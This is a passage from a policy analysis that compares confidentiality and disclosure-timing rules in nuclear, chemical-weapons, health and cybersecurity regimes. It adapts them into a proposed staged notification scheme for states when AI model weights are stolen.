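Governments quickly agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when neighbouring countries learned of the radioactive release from their own instruments. Article 5 requires the notifying state to provide eight kinds of data, as far as it has them, including the time and place of the accident, the facility, the assumed or established cause, the make-up of the release, weather conditions, monitoring results, and the protective measures taken or planned outside the site. Recipients may use this information without restriction unless the sender provided it in confidence.

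The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the only nuclear treaty compared here that combines a required list of contents with a right to mark information as confidential. A government cannot omit the cause of an accident from its notice because it is embarrassing, but it can limit who sees it. The convention contains no general security exception like paragraph 2 of CPPNM Article 6. Governments could accept this partly because data on a radioactive cloud give little help to an attacker, and partly because they kept their most secret activities out of the duty to notify, leaving reports of nuclear weapon accidents voluntary.

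A weight-breach agreement could use the same combination if it limited the required list to facts that recipients need and thieves mostly know already. The list would include the model's identity, its main capabilities, the period of access and whether the thief took all of the weights, but only the broad category of the entry route. This list is an inference from the sorting exercise above, and no government has proposed it.

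The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2005, requires states in Article 7 to inform one another without delay of offences and of preparations for them. The article then repeats the 1979 wording of CPPNM Article 6 almost exactly, including the exceptions for national law and security. It has no consent rule, which governments added to the CPPNM less than three months later. Article 7 also refers to exchanging "accurate and verified" information. A state could use that standard to justify weeks of silence after a weight breach, since a developer may take that long to confirm what the intruder copied.

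| Rules | Must the notice contain certain facts? | May the sender withhold information? | Must the recipient keep it confidential? | Does passing it on need consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPNM, 1979 text | No list | Yes, under national law, for state security or to protect nuclear material | Yes | No |
| CPPNM, as amended in 2005 | No list | Yes, on the same grounds and also to protect nuclear facilities | Yes | Yes |
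| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Yes, eight kinds of data | No general right | Only by implication | No express rule |
| Nuclear terrorism convention, 2005 | No list | Yes, on the same grounds as the 1979 CPPNM | Yes | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes, detailed declarations | Only in part, mainly by shielding unrelated items from inspectors | Yes, according to classification level | Yes, before the organisation releases it |

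The IHR also combine required facts with limits on sharing, which Article 11 sets out.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex

The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows foreign inspectors into private factories. Chemical companies feared that inspections would expose their manufacturing processes to competitors, so the negotiators added an Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information. States must still declare their chemical activities in detail to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but they can decide how sensitive each item is.

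At the OPCW, information is confidential if the state that provided it designates it so. The Director-General can also treat it as confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the state or the working of the treaty. The OPCW's confidentiality policy sorts this information into three levels, RESTRICTED, PROTECTED and HIGHLY PROTECTED, according to the harm a leak could do. Staff see only what they need for their jobs and sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state that receives confidential information from the OPCW must protect it at the assigned level and, on request, explain how it handles it. By contrast, a state that receives a notice under the CPPNM does not have to explain where it keeps the notice.

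Member states revised the policy in a decision published by the OPCW (2017), and several of the changes would matter for weight breaches. They extended the staff rules to consultants and contractors, whom a government would almost certainly need when it examines a stolen model. They replaced a definition of computer material based on disks, tapes and diskettes with one that covers any computing or communications device. They also extended states' rights during ordinary inspections to fact-finding missions and emergency operations, which the old wording left out.

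The policy bars inspectors from recording or passing on secrets they come across by accident. They must protect such information as if it were HIGHLY PROTECTED until the inspected state chooses another level. A foreign expert helping to investigate a weight theft could easily see unrelated secrets, such as the developer's next training method. The same rule would protect these without anyone first having to decide how sensitive they are.

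When someone suspects a leak, the Director-General investigates and can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission with its own rules considers cases that involve both a state and the organisation. This makes the annex unusual, because a government that believes the organisation has leaked its secrets can complain to the commission. But the annex exempts the OPCW itself from liability for leaks by its staff.

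Negotiators tried to carry this system over to biological weapons. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, reproduced the draft rules from a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that governments were then negotiating. The protocol never came into being, because the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Its confidentiality rules are still a useful quarry for an AI agreement, since they fill in steps that a shorter clause leaves out:

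- The source state can classify information, and its classification binds the organisation.
- The criteria are the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a person or a company, and the advantage it could give to others.
- The organisation logs every access to a confidential file and keeps the log for ten years.
- It stores files, as far as it can, in a form that does not directly identify the facility concerned.
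- After a suspected leak, the Director-General must open an inquiry promptly and tell the states and staff named in the allegation at once.
- If consultations do not resolve the complaint within 60 days, any of the states involved can take it to a Confidentiality Commission, which can use mediation or arbitration.

The draft commission could also hear disputes between two states, which are the more likely kind after a weight-breach notice because such notices will often pass directly between governments. Another clause barred the organisation from handling confidential information until its members had approved the confidentiality rules. The US and Chinese governments could likewise agree how to protect a notice before either has to send one. If a theft happened before they agreed, however, they would have no channel for the notice, so a short interim rule would be safer than waiting for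 a complete system.

No organisation comparable to the OPCW, which has several hundred staff, its own security office and decades of practice, exists for weight-breach notices. Two governments can apply logging and purpose limits between themselves, but a commission and a common classification system need an institution to run them.

### Weak points in the rules

The first difficulty with paragraph 2 of CPPNM Article 6 is who decides whether disclosure "would jeopardize" security. Some treaties expressly leave that decision to the state. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, lets a government withhold information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests. Article 6 lacks the words "it considers", so an arbitrator or court could in principle disagree with the sender.

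The words "it considers" in a treaty do not give a state unlimited discretion. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice examined a legal assistance treaty that let a state refuse a request if it considered that compliance might harm its security. The court accepted that France had very wide discretion but held that it had to use it in good faith. France lost on a narrower point, because it had not given reasons for its refusal, as the treaty also required. Article 6 contains no duty to give reasons, but a weight-breach clause could add one with little burden on the sender. The sender could write only "withheld to protect an intelligence source", although in a very small case even that may reveal too much.

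Outside review of a state's decision to withhold information is unlikely under the CPPNM. The treaty allows disputes to go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out. China did so when it joined in 1989, and the United States did so for disputes about the amendment. Even if a case were heard, the evidence a judge would need is the information the state refuses to show. A more realistic check on abuse of secrecy is for other states to compare notices over time.

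The words "consistent with their national law" weaken the recipient's side. A recipient whose law requires disclosure can release a confidential notice without breaching paragraph 1, or at least has a good argument that it can. Freedom-of-information laws are the obvious example:

- In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified documents. Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification, presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security. But an official still has to classify the document.
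- In the United Kingdom, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts confidential information obtained from another state. For most departments the exemption is qualified, so officials must also weigh the public interest in releasing it.
- EU institutions must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations, under Regulation 1049/2001. They can release a document classified as sensitive only if its originator agrees.

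These laws protect a foreign notice reasonably well if an official handles it correctly on arrival. The risk comes from routine copies, such as a summary in an ordinary ministerial briefing or an unmarked meeting note in a technical agency's files. A notifying state can reduce this risk by asking in advance which disclosure law applies and by stating in the notice that it provides the information in confidence.

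The third weakness is the lack of any penalty for leaks. Article 7 of the CPPNM lists the acts that states must make crimes, including theft, smuggling, sabotage and threats, but it does not include leaking a confidential notice. A state whose notice leaks can protest and, under general international law, claim reparation from the recipient that broke its promise. But it must first prove which recipient leaked the notice, which may be impossible if it sent the same text to twelve governments. If it responds by sending less information next time, the recipients that kept the notice confidential lose as much as the one that leaked it.

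### Agreements on classified information

Governments that regularly share secrets address several of these weaknesses in a separate agreement. The United States calls its versions general security of information agreements, and has one with Japan and one with the EU, both from 2007. Their terms differ, but they usually begin with a table that matches the two sides' classification levels, so that a document marked SECRET by one side gets equivalent treatment from the other. Typically, the recipient may show the document only to people who have a security clearance and need to see it, may use it only for the purpose the sender provided it for, and needs written approval to give it to a third country. It must also report any loss or suspected leak, investigate it and tell the sender the outcome. Security officials from each side can visit the other to see how it stores documents.

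For a weight-breach notice, these terms replace the vague "appropriate measures" with procedures that both sides have already tested. They also limit the purposes for which the recipient may use the information. CPPNM Article 6 restricts who may receive information but has no express rule on what the recipient may do with it. Without such a rule, a government could pass the useful parts of a notice's description of a stolen model to its own AI programme without showing the document to anyone outside the state. The 1986 convention on assistance after a nuclear accident, a companion to the Early Notification Convention, has a similar limit on use.

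Agreements to protect shared classified information work best between allies, but even allies can use them as bargaining tools. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime labour, South Korea announced that it would end its military information agreement with Japan. It suspended the decision in November, hours before the agreement would have lapsed. The United States and China have no publicly known agreement of this kind, and neither is likely to let the other's security officials inspect the places where it stores classified documents. The state that most needs a warning may therefore be unable to receive it in classified form.

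Clearance is another obstacle, because much of the work after a weight theft falls to security engineers at AI developers and cloud companies, many of whom are not cleared. A classified notice may reach the recipient's intelligence service within an hour but may not reach its cloud companies until officials have written an unclassified version. If the sender writes that version itself, it avoids the delay and the risk that a foreign official removes the wrong details.

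### Applying the rules to stolen weights

A weight-breach version of paragraph 2 could let a state withhold anything that its law forbids it to communicate, or that would jeopardise its security or the security of model weights and the systems that hold them. Much of Article 6 carries over with similarly small changes. The provisions on information provided in confidence and originator consent, and the exception for state security, apply regardless of what was stolen. The sender's right to choose which states are concerned also carries over, and it matters more for model weights than for nuclear material because one of the states the sender might notify may be responsible for the theft.

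The nuclear rules on recovery have no useful equivalent for model weights. Under Article 5, states exchange information partly to find stolen material and must ensure its return, but returning stolen weights achieves little when the thief can keep a copy. A weight-breach notice is mainly meant to help other states prepare for the model's use, so it needs more information about the model's capabilities and less about where the weights were last known to be than a nuclear notice does.

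The treaty's exclusion of military material would also cause problems if applied to model weights. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recorded testimony that US negotiators wanted this exclusion to be explicit to protect national security. Guards can keep weapons material apart from reactor fuel, but a company may sell the same model to businesses and to a defence ministry, so a thief who copies the weights takes both products. An agreement that excluded "military models" could exclude most of the models worth stealing, while one that included them would mean asking states to describe tools that their own forces use. A workable compromise might cover the model but exclude information about its military uses.

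The hardest problems arise because a private company holds the secret. The CPPNM's principles call on states to license nuclear sites and to give licence holders the main responsibility for security. A government can therefore order a nuclear operator to hand over information and keep it confidential. Few governments license AI developers, so a notifying state may not have this power over them.

Even if a government keeps its notice confidential, the company may have to disclose the breach publicly. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Attorney General can delay this on grounds of national security or public safety. The disclosure need not include technical details that would hinder the company's response, but it would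 reveal that an incident had occurred. A government that has promised other states a week of secrecy should check whether the developer, or a listed company that owns part of it, has a filing due.

Under Article 6, the sending state controls onward sharing, and the company whose secret is in the notice has no say. A government could let a recipient pass the size of a stolen model to a third state and its developers without asking the company that kept the figure secret. National law may give companies some protection. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets unless the law authorises it, which would give American officials a basis for withholding under the first ground in paragraph 2. Companies in states without such a law would have less protection.

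The EU's NIS2 directive, a law on cybersecurity in important sectors, requires authorities to inform other affected member states of significant incidents where appropriate. When they do, they must protect the security and commercial interests of the organisation that suffered the incident and keep the information it provided confidential. An agreement between states could include this duty with little change. The directive covers cloud and data-centre providers, among others, so it may already apply to some weight thefts, depending on where the developer stored the model. The draft biological weapons protocol went further and would also have let a state bring a complaint on behalf of a company harmed by a leak.

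Governments also have to stop the consent rule from delaying defenders. Suppose a foreign cyber agency receives a notice with a list of network addresses on a Friday evening. The agency wants to give the list to three cloud companies, and if they count as third parties, it needs permission from an office that may be closed until Monday. The thief could have moved by then. The sender can prevent this by giving consent in the notice itself, naming the kinds of organisation that may receive each part. For other recipients, it can include the phone number of an official who can decide at any hour. Article 6 binds only states, so the recipient government would need a contract or a national law to hold a company that receives the list to the same conditions.

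### Confidentiality in draft AI treaties

Published proposals for AI treaties have paid little attention to this problem. In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would restrict large training runs, monitor AI chips and set up an international technical body to check compliance. It does include a confidentiality clause, which would require the part of that body that collects information from member states to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, and to keep secure channels for confidential reports. The wording resembles that of the duty nuclear safeguards agreements place on the IAEA.

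The clause protects what a central body learns about its members, and a notice from one state to another would need further rules. The draft was meant to detect forbidden training, so its focus on information flowing to the central body is understandable. If that body also received reports of weight theft, it would hold a list of recent break-ins at the world's leading developers. A general promise to take precautions would then look weak beside the chemical weapons rules on confidentiality levels, access and leaks.

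Governments began signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024. Article 25 asks parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, on AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no terms for keeping that information confidential. Under Article 3, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, so a government could treat a weight theft as a national security matter and share nothing.

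## When information goes to other states and when it is made public

A government that decides to share a detail must also decide when to share it. Early release may warn the thief, while late release may leave other developers open to the same attack. The CPPNM offers little help with timing beyond the phrase "as soon as possible". The International Health Regulations are more useful because they set out who hears about a disease outbreak first and what has to happen before WHO tells everyone else.

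### How Article 11 works

Under Article 6 of the Regulations, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a joint response. The state reports to WHO alone, and Article 11 governs what WHO does with the report. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the current text.

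Paragraph 1 requires WHO to send all states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. WHO "should" also pass on information that might help them prevent similar incidents. For stolen weights, the equivalent would be telling other developers how the thief got in.

Paragraph 2 limits paragraph 1. It covers information that a state volunteers about an event on its own territory, and reports by a state that finds imported cases of a disease. WHO may use this information to verify and assess the event and to offer help. But it must not make the information "generally available" to other states unless the state that supplied it agrees, or one of these conditions is met:

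- WHO's Director-General has determined that the event is an emergency of international concern.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the affected state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods that may be affected calls for international control measures immediately.

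The word "generally" seems to allow WHO to warn one neighbouring country while the restriction still applies, though the article does not say so.

The restriction does not cover what WHO learns from newspapers, doctors or other unofficial sources, which fall under Article 9. A government that reports promptly therefore keeps more control over its information than one that waits for WHO to find out. An agreement on weight breaches could create the same incentive.

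The same article would be a poor model for protecting intelligence sources. When WHO asks a state about an unofficial report, it normally reveals where the report came from and may keep the source confidential only "where it is duly justified". A government that learned of a weight theft by intercepting messages would want its source kept confidential by default.

Under paragraph 3, WHO must consult the affected state before making information available. The state can object but cannot veto the release. Under paragraph 4, once WHO has given states the information covered by paragraph 2, it may also publish that information if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*, an article on WHO's public bulletins, describes the Regulations as requiring WHO to inform the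 public as well as states, but paragraph 4 lets WHO choose whether to publish.

### The restricted website

WHO shares information with governments through the Event Information Site, which WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* describes as a secure, password-protected website for alerts about acute health risks. Its users are the national focal points, the offices that states must keep reachable at all times, and the site lists their contact details. According to slides by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023), WHO's office for the Americas, WHO provides the information in confidence under Article 11 of the International Health Regulations. A posting describes the current situation and the response so far, assesses the event against the Regulations' criteria, and gives WHO's view of the risk and its advice.

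WHO does not post most events on its restricted site. In an average month, its emergency programme handles 35 new events, posts 10 there and publishes five in its public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News, according to slides by PAHO (2023). The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise* also notes that WHO lists only some of the events it follows. A government that reports a weak signal can therefore expect most such reports to go no further, which probably makes it more willing to report.

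WHO can post information on the site quickly. China confirmed the first human infections with the H7N9 bird flu virus on 31 March 2013 and notified WHO the next day, and WHO posted the news that same day. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, which covers the Western Pacific up to January 2017, found that the median time from report to posting was 1.62 days. WHO posted 62 of 177 updates on the day it received them.

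The people at each end of the system are less reliable. WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of focal points in 2017, but about a fifth of the staff mainly responsible changed each year. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* found that some offices could not be reached at all times and that many needed approval inside their own governments before acting. Some also worried about how WHO might use what they reported. The study found no evidence of deliberate non-compliance, but it relied on the focal points' own accounts. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5% of respondents said they had once decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

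The US–China channel has no publicly named operator, so it has not reached the stage where these problems arise. A shared site for weight breaches would also have a problem that the health site mostly lacks, because a member government that ordered the theft would see anything posted for all members. Those posts would have to contain only details that are safe for the thief to read.

### The 2024 amendments

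The amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 barely changed Article 11. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks every addition and deletion, shows one change to the article, which adds "including a pandemic emergency" after "public health emergency of international concern" in the first of the four conditions. A pandemic emergency is a new, higher category of public health emergency of international concern, so such an event would have met the old condition too.

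A change to Article 10 matters more. If a state refuses WHO's offer to help assess an event, the old text, in WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), said WHO "may" share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. The new text says "should". Article 8 has the same change, so states "should" now keep WHO advised of events that are too uncertain to notify formally. Article 11 protects these consultations in the same way as formal notifications.

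WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, which dates from after December 2025, lists the amendments as in force for 184 of the 197 parties. It shows nine states still under the earlier text because they rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. The Netherlands also rejected them. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia did not, but they had rejected an earlier change that shortened the waiting period, so the 2024 amendments were due to take effect for them a year later, in September 2026. Germany rejected the amendments at first but is no longer on WHO's list. Several governments had said they only needed their parliaments' approval, so the list may have shortened further.

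The old "may" in Article 10 therefore still applies to the United States, home to many of the leading AI developers. Washington seems to have refused because it feared that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. American negotiators would probably raise the same objection to an international body that could release information about a breach at an American company.

### Tanzania and suspected Ebola in 2019

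On 10 September 2019, during an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO heard unofficially that a woman with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, in neighbouring Tanzania. The next day it heard, again unofficially, that a laboratory test had been positive. Tanzania told WHO on 14 September that it had no Ebola cases, but despite several requests it did not provide the clinical details or test results behind this statement.

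On 21 September, WHO made the matter public in Disease Outbreak News. It described the unofficial reports, recorded Tanzania's denial and wrote that the information it had received was too limited to determine the cause of the illness. WHO does not often criticise a member state this openly.

Tanzania's foreign ministry summoned WHO's representative within days to explain the statement, and the government denied hiding an outbreak. By the end of the month, the United States and Britain had updated their travel advice to mention the unexplained illness. No Ebola outbreak in Tanzania became known afterwards.

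Although Tanzania would not cooperate, WHO's public statement let other governments judge the risk for themselves and decide what to tell travellers. But it also strained relations with a government whose help WHO still needed. Consequences like the travel advice make officials reluctant to report in the first place, and if Tanzania was right about the cause, it faced that advice over a disease it did not have.

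WHO could speak up because it had information from other sources. After a weight breach, a cloud company or a foreign intelligence service could be in a similar position if it found the stolen model before the developer's government admitted the theft. But there would be no international body to weigh the conflicting accounts. If the United States published evidence that a Chinese developer had lost its weights, or China published such evidence about an American developer, many readers would see it as an accusation, even if it were accurate.

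### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices. Its reporting duties were due to begin on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. It sends these reports through a shared platform to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team must then pass the report without delay to the teams in other countries where the product is on the market.

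The team may delay this step in exceptional circumstances, on "justified cybersecurity-related grounds" and only for as long as strictly necessary. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, and one recognised reason is that it is already working with researchers through a coordinated process to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. There is no maximum period, but the team must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to forward the report.

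The Act restricts sharing further in the gravest cases. These arise when the manufacturer indicates that attackers have used the flaw only in the country whose team received the report, that sharing would risk harming that country's essential interests, or that sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. Even ENISA then learns at first only that a report exists, what the product is, the general nature of the attack and that someone has raised security grounds. ENISA can recommend releasing the full report if it sees a risk to the whole EU market.

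The Act required the European Commission to define the grounds for delay in more detail by December 2025. The reporting duty is so new that there appears to be no public record of a team using the delay. It is therefore not yet clear whether "strictly necessary" will mean days or months.

The outline is the most useful idea here for weight breaches. It lets a government withhold the details of a theft while still telling someone on the first day that those details exist, which makes the delay harder to forget or quietly extend. But it requires a trusted body such as ENISA to receive the outline, and the United States and China have no such body in common.

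The Act would not always apply to a weight theft, because it covers product flaws and serious incidents that affect product security. In the earlier example of a flawed remote-login product, the vendor would have to report the flaw if it sells the product in the EU. Twenty or more national teams might then learn of the flaw while the developer's government was still deciding whom to tell. An official who plans to keep the entry route secret should ask the vendor early what it must report and to whom.

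### The US securities rule

Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act are confidential, but the 2023 disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to report publicly. A company has four business days to disclose an incident, starting when it decides that the incident is material to investors. It must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the decision can still take weeks.

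The SEC's original proposal, in March 2022, would have required companies to give more detail, including whether an incident was still going on, whether the attacker had stolen or altered data and whether they had fixed the problem. Many companies and trade groups objected that this would help attackers find systems that were still vulnerable. The final rule, adopted in July 2023, dropped those items and requires companies to disclose the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business.

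Unlike the proposal, the final rule also lets the Attorney General delay a filing, but only by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, and only for national security, a third can add up to 60 more. Any delay beyond these 120 days requires a special order from the SEC. Companies submit requests through the FBI, which warned that it would not process a request unless the company made it immediately after deciding that the incident was material.

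At least two companies have disclosed that they used the provision. The telephone company AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call records. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim. By then the authorities had arrested at least one person.

The second case is closer to weight theft. F5, an American company whose equipment manages network traffic for many governments and large firms, learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a state had been in its systems. They had taken part of its main product's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in public disclosure on 12 September. On 15 October, F5 disclosed the theft and released fixes for dozens of flaws, and CISA ordered federal agencies to install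 them within days. Britain's cyber agency published its own advice that day, which suggests that it had heard in advance. Because the fixes came with the announcement, F5 customers could protect themselves the same afternoon. If F5 had announced the theft in August, attackers would have learned that its equipment had unfixed flaws. But the delay also meant that for about two months customers did not know to look harder for intruders.

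F5's fixes closed flaws but could not undo the theft of its source code. When model weights are stolen, the harm from the theft itself is much larger, and waiting for a fix does not reduce it.

Criminals have also tried to use the deadline to pressure victims. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV claimed to have hacked the software company MeridianLink and said it had complained to the SEC that the company had not reported the attack. The rule did not yet apply. A thief who has copied weights could threaten a listed developer in the same way.

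| Rules | Who decides on delay? | On what grounds? | For how long? | What goes out meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHR Article 11 | WHO, after consulting the affected state | Delay is the default until one of four conditions is met | No limit | Whatever the state agrees to share |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The national response team | Cybersecurity reasons, in exceptional circumstances | As long as strictly necessary, with an expected end date | The full report to ENISA, or an outline in the gravest cases |
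| SEC rule | The US Attorney General | Substantial risk to national security or public safety | 30 days, then 30, then 60 in extraordinary cases | Nothing to investors |

### Fixed dates or fixes

Software researchers have argued for two decades about whether to publish a flaw on a set date or wait until the vendor has fixed it. The main argument for waiting, which F5 illustrates, is that publishing before a fix helps attackers more than customers. The main argument against it is that the vendor then decides the timing and, without pressure, may take a year to fix the flaw.

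Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and normally publishes the technical details when that time runs out. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that customers can install it. By its own count, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadlines probably helped, although vendors were also improving their procedures for other reasons.

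A rigid publication date can make a flaw public just before its fix is available. In January 2015, Google's Project Zero kept to its deadline and published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google had put a principle ahead of customers. Google later added a short grace period for vendors that are about to release a fix.

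Project Zero gives vendors only seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using. This is the closer comparison for a weight breach, because the thief has already used the way in. Since July 2025, the team has also announced the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within a week of reporting any flaw, without giving technical details. Like the outline under the Cyber Resilience Act, this gives people advance notice but gives attackers little they can use.

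A fixed date also keeps the recipient government from reading a motive into the timing of a notice. If the sender chooses the date, a notice that arrives on the eve of trade talks will look like a bargaining move. A fixed date also keeps a government from waiting indefinitely because the news is embarrassing. The disadvantage is that a thief who knows the rule, and can guess when the developer discovered the theft, can work out how much time is left before the warning goes out.

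Deciding when to disclose looks easier if the theft and the flaw have separate deadlines. It makes sense to withhold details of the flaw until the vendor fixes it, with an outer limit in case the fix never comes. News of the theft itself should go out by a fixed date, because nobody can reverse the loss of the weights and waiting for a fix would delay the news indefinitely.

### A release sequence for weight breaches

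The sequence below is an inference from the health and cybersecurity rules, and no government has adopted or tested it. It assumes an agreement with several parties, but a channel between two states would skip the second stage.

| Stage | What starts it? | Who hears? | What do they hear? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good evidence that an intruder reached the weights | The vendor, developers with the same weakness, and states that can help or are likely targets | Specifics for those who can fix the weakness; an outline for states | 24 hours after assessing the evidence |
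| 2 | Confirmation that the weights left the developer's systems | All parties | The model and its capabilities, the period of access, whether the thief took all or part, and the category of entry route; the specific flaw once a fix exists | 7 days after confirmation, or up to 30 days later with written reasons |
| 3 | A fix is out, a reliable account is already public, or someone is using the model to cause harm | The public | That the theft happened and what people can do; a technical account 30 days after the fix | 120 days after confirmation |

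The 24 hours come from the Health Regulations and the Cyber Resilience Act. The seven days and the wait after a fix follow Project Zero, and the 30-day extension and the 120-day limit follow the SEC rule. All these periods are starting points for negotiation. The seven days are the most doubtful, because a developer may need longer to work out what a stolen model can do.

Suppose a developer finds on 1 June that an intruder reached its weights, and confirms on 4 June that the thief copied all of them. The vendor of the flawed product and other developers that use it hear by 2 June, and all parties hear by 11 June. The government can announce the theft once the vendor releases a fix on 20 June, and the technical account follows on 20 July. If the vendor never produced a fix, the government would still have to announce the theft by 2 October, without naming the flaw.

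Adopting Article 11 unchanged would not produce this sequence, because its third condition lets WHO release information when control measures are unlikely to stop the spread. Almost every copied model would meet that condition from the first hour, since nobody can make the thief delete the file, so the restriction would almost never apply. Confirmation that the weights were copied is a better test. If an intruder reached the weights but copied nothing, the case would stay at stage 1, where states could keep one another advised in confidence, much as they do with WHO under Article 8.

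A government might have good reason to delay stage 2. The police may be days away from an arrest, as they probably were for part of the AT&T delay, or the likely thief may be one of the parties. If a party is the suspect, the notifying state could leave it out, as Article 5 of the CPPNM allows, but a government that later discovers it was the only one not told will realize it was suspected. Delaying stage 2 for everyone reveals less. The delay should be as short as possible and should not hold up stage 1, since developers who share the weakness need the specifics whether or not an arrest is close.

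Outside events can also force the stages to happen at the same time. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes how WHO told governments through their focal points and the public through its website. The virus was already in several countries, so little was left to keep confidential. The same could happen after a weight theft if the thief posts the model online, a journalist hears about the theft or a listed developer has to file with the SEC. Officials can foresee only the filing, so they can send the stage 2 notice a day before it and, if four business days are too few, immediately ask the Attorney General for more time. For the other events, they need a short public statement that the developer and the government have already agreed, because they may have only an hour to release it.

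## Marking a notice with limits on onward sharing

A staged release fails if the first recipients pass the notice on immediately, so the sender has to state in the notice how widely each part may be shared. Cybersecurity teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels. It began in a British government centre in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, took over the standard in 2015 and published the current version, 2.0, in August 2022.

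FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* lets the source of the information pick the label and add further limits, which recipients must follow. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get the source's explicit permission. The source is also responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels, which a response team will already know but a foreign ministry may never have seen.

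### The five labels

FIRST officially counts four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER, but in practice a sender chooses among five.

| Label | Who may see the information | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting | Acting on it carries a significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved |
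| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Members of the recipient's organisation who need to know | Recipients need colleagues' help to act, and sharing outside the organisation is risky |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | As above, but clients must also act to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | A wider group would benefit from knowing |
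| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

FIRST defines an organisation as a group with formal membership whose members follow common policies. Clients are the people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. A community is a looser group with shared goals, practices and informal trust. It can be as large as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country.

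AMBER allows one step of onward sharing. Under CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), a government agency that gives AMBER information to a client must relabel the copy AMBER+STRICT, so that the client does not pass it on. Otherwise each client could share the information with its own clients, and AMBER information would soon spread as widely as GREEN.

A GREEN marking restricts sharing less than many officials would expect. If the sender does not define the community that may receive the notice, recipients may assume that it means everyone who works in cyber defence. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2024) even allows a recipient to present a GREEN report to the public at a security conference, which a weight thief could attend, as long as nobody posts the slides online.

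### Which ministry, and which companies?

FIRST wrote these definitions for response teams and companies, and they become ambiguous when one government writes to another. The wording proposed below is an inference from the guidance, and no government has used it in a weight-breach notice.

The word "organisation" could mean a ministry, a whole government or a state. CISA tells American officials not to take AMBER+STRICT information outside their "immediate agency" without permission. The Belgian centre instead asks whether a colleague belongs to the same legal entity. In Belgium and France, ministries generally have no legal personality apart from the state, so on a literal reading an AMBER+STRICT notice could go to every ministry. The same notice would stop at a single agency in Washington. A sender can settle the matter in two sentences:

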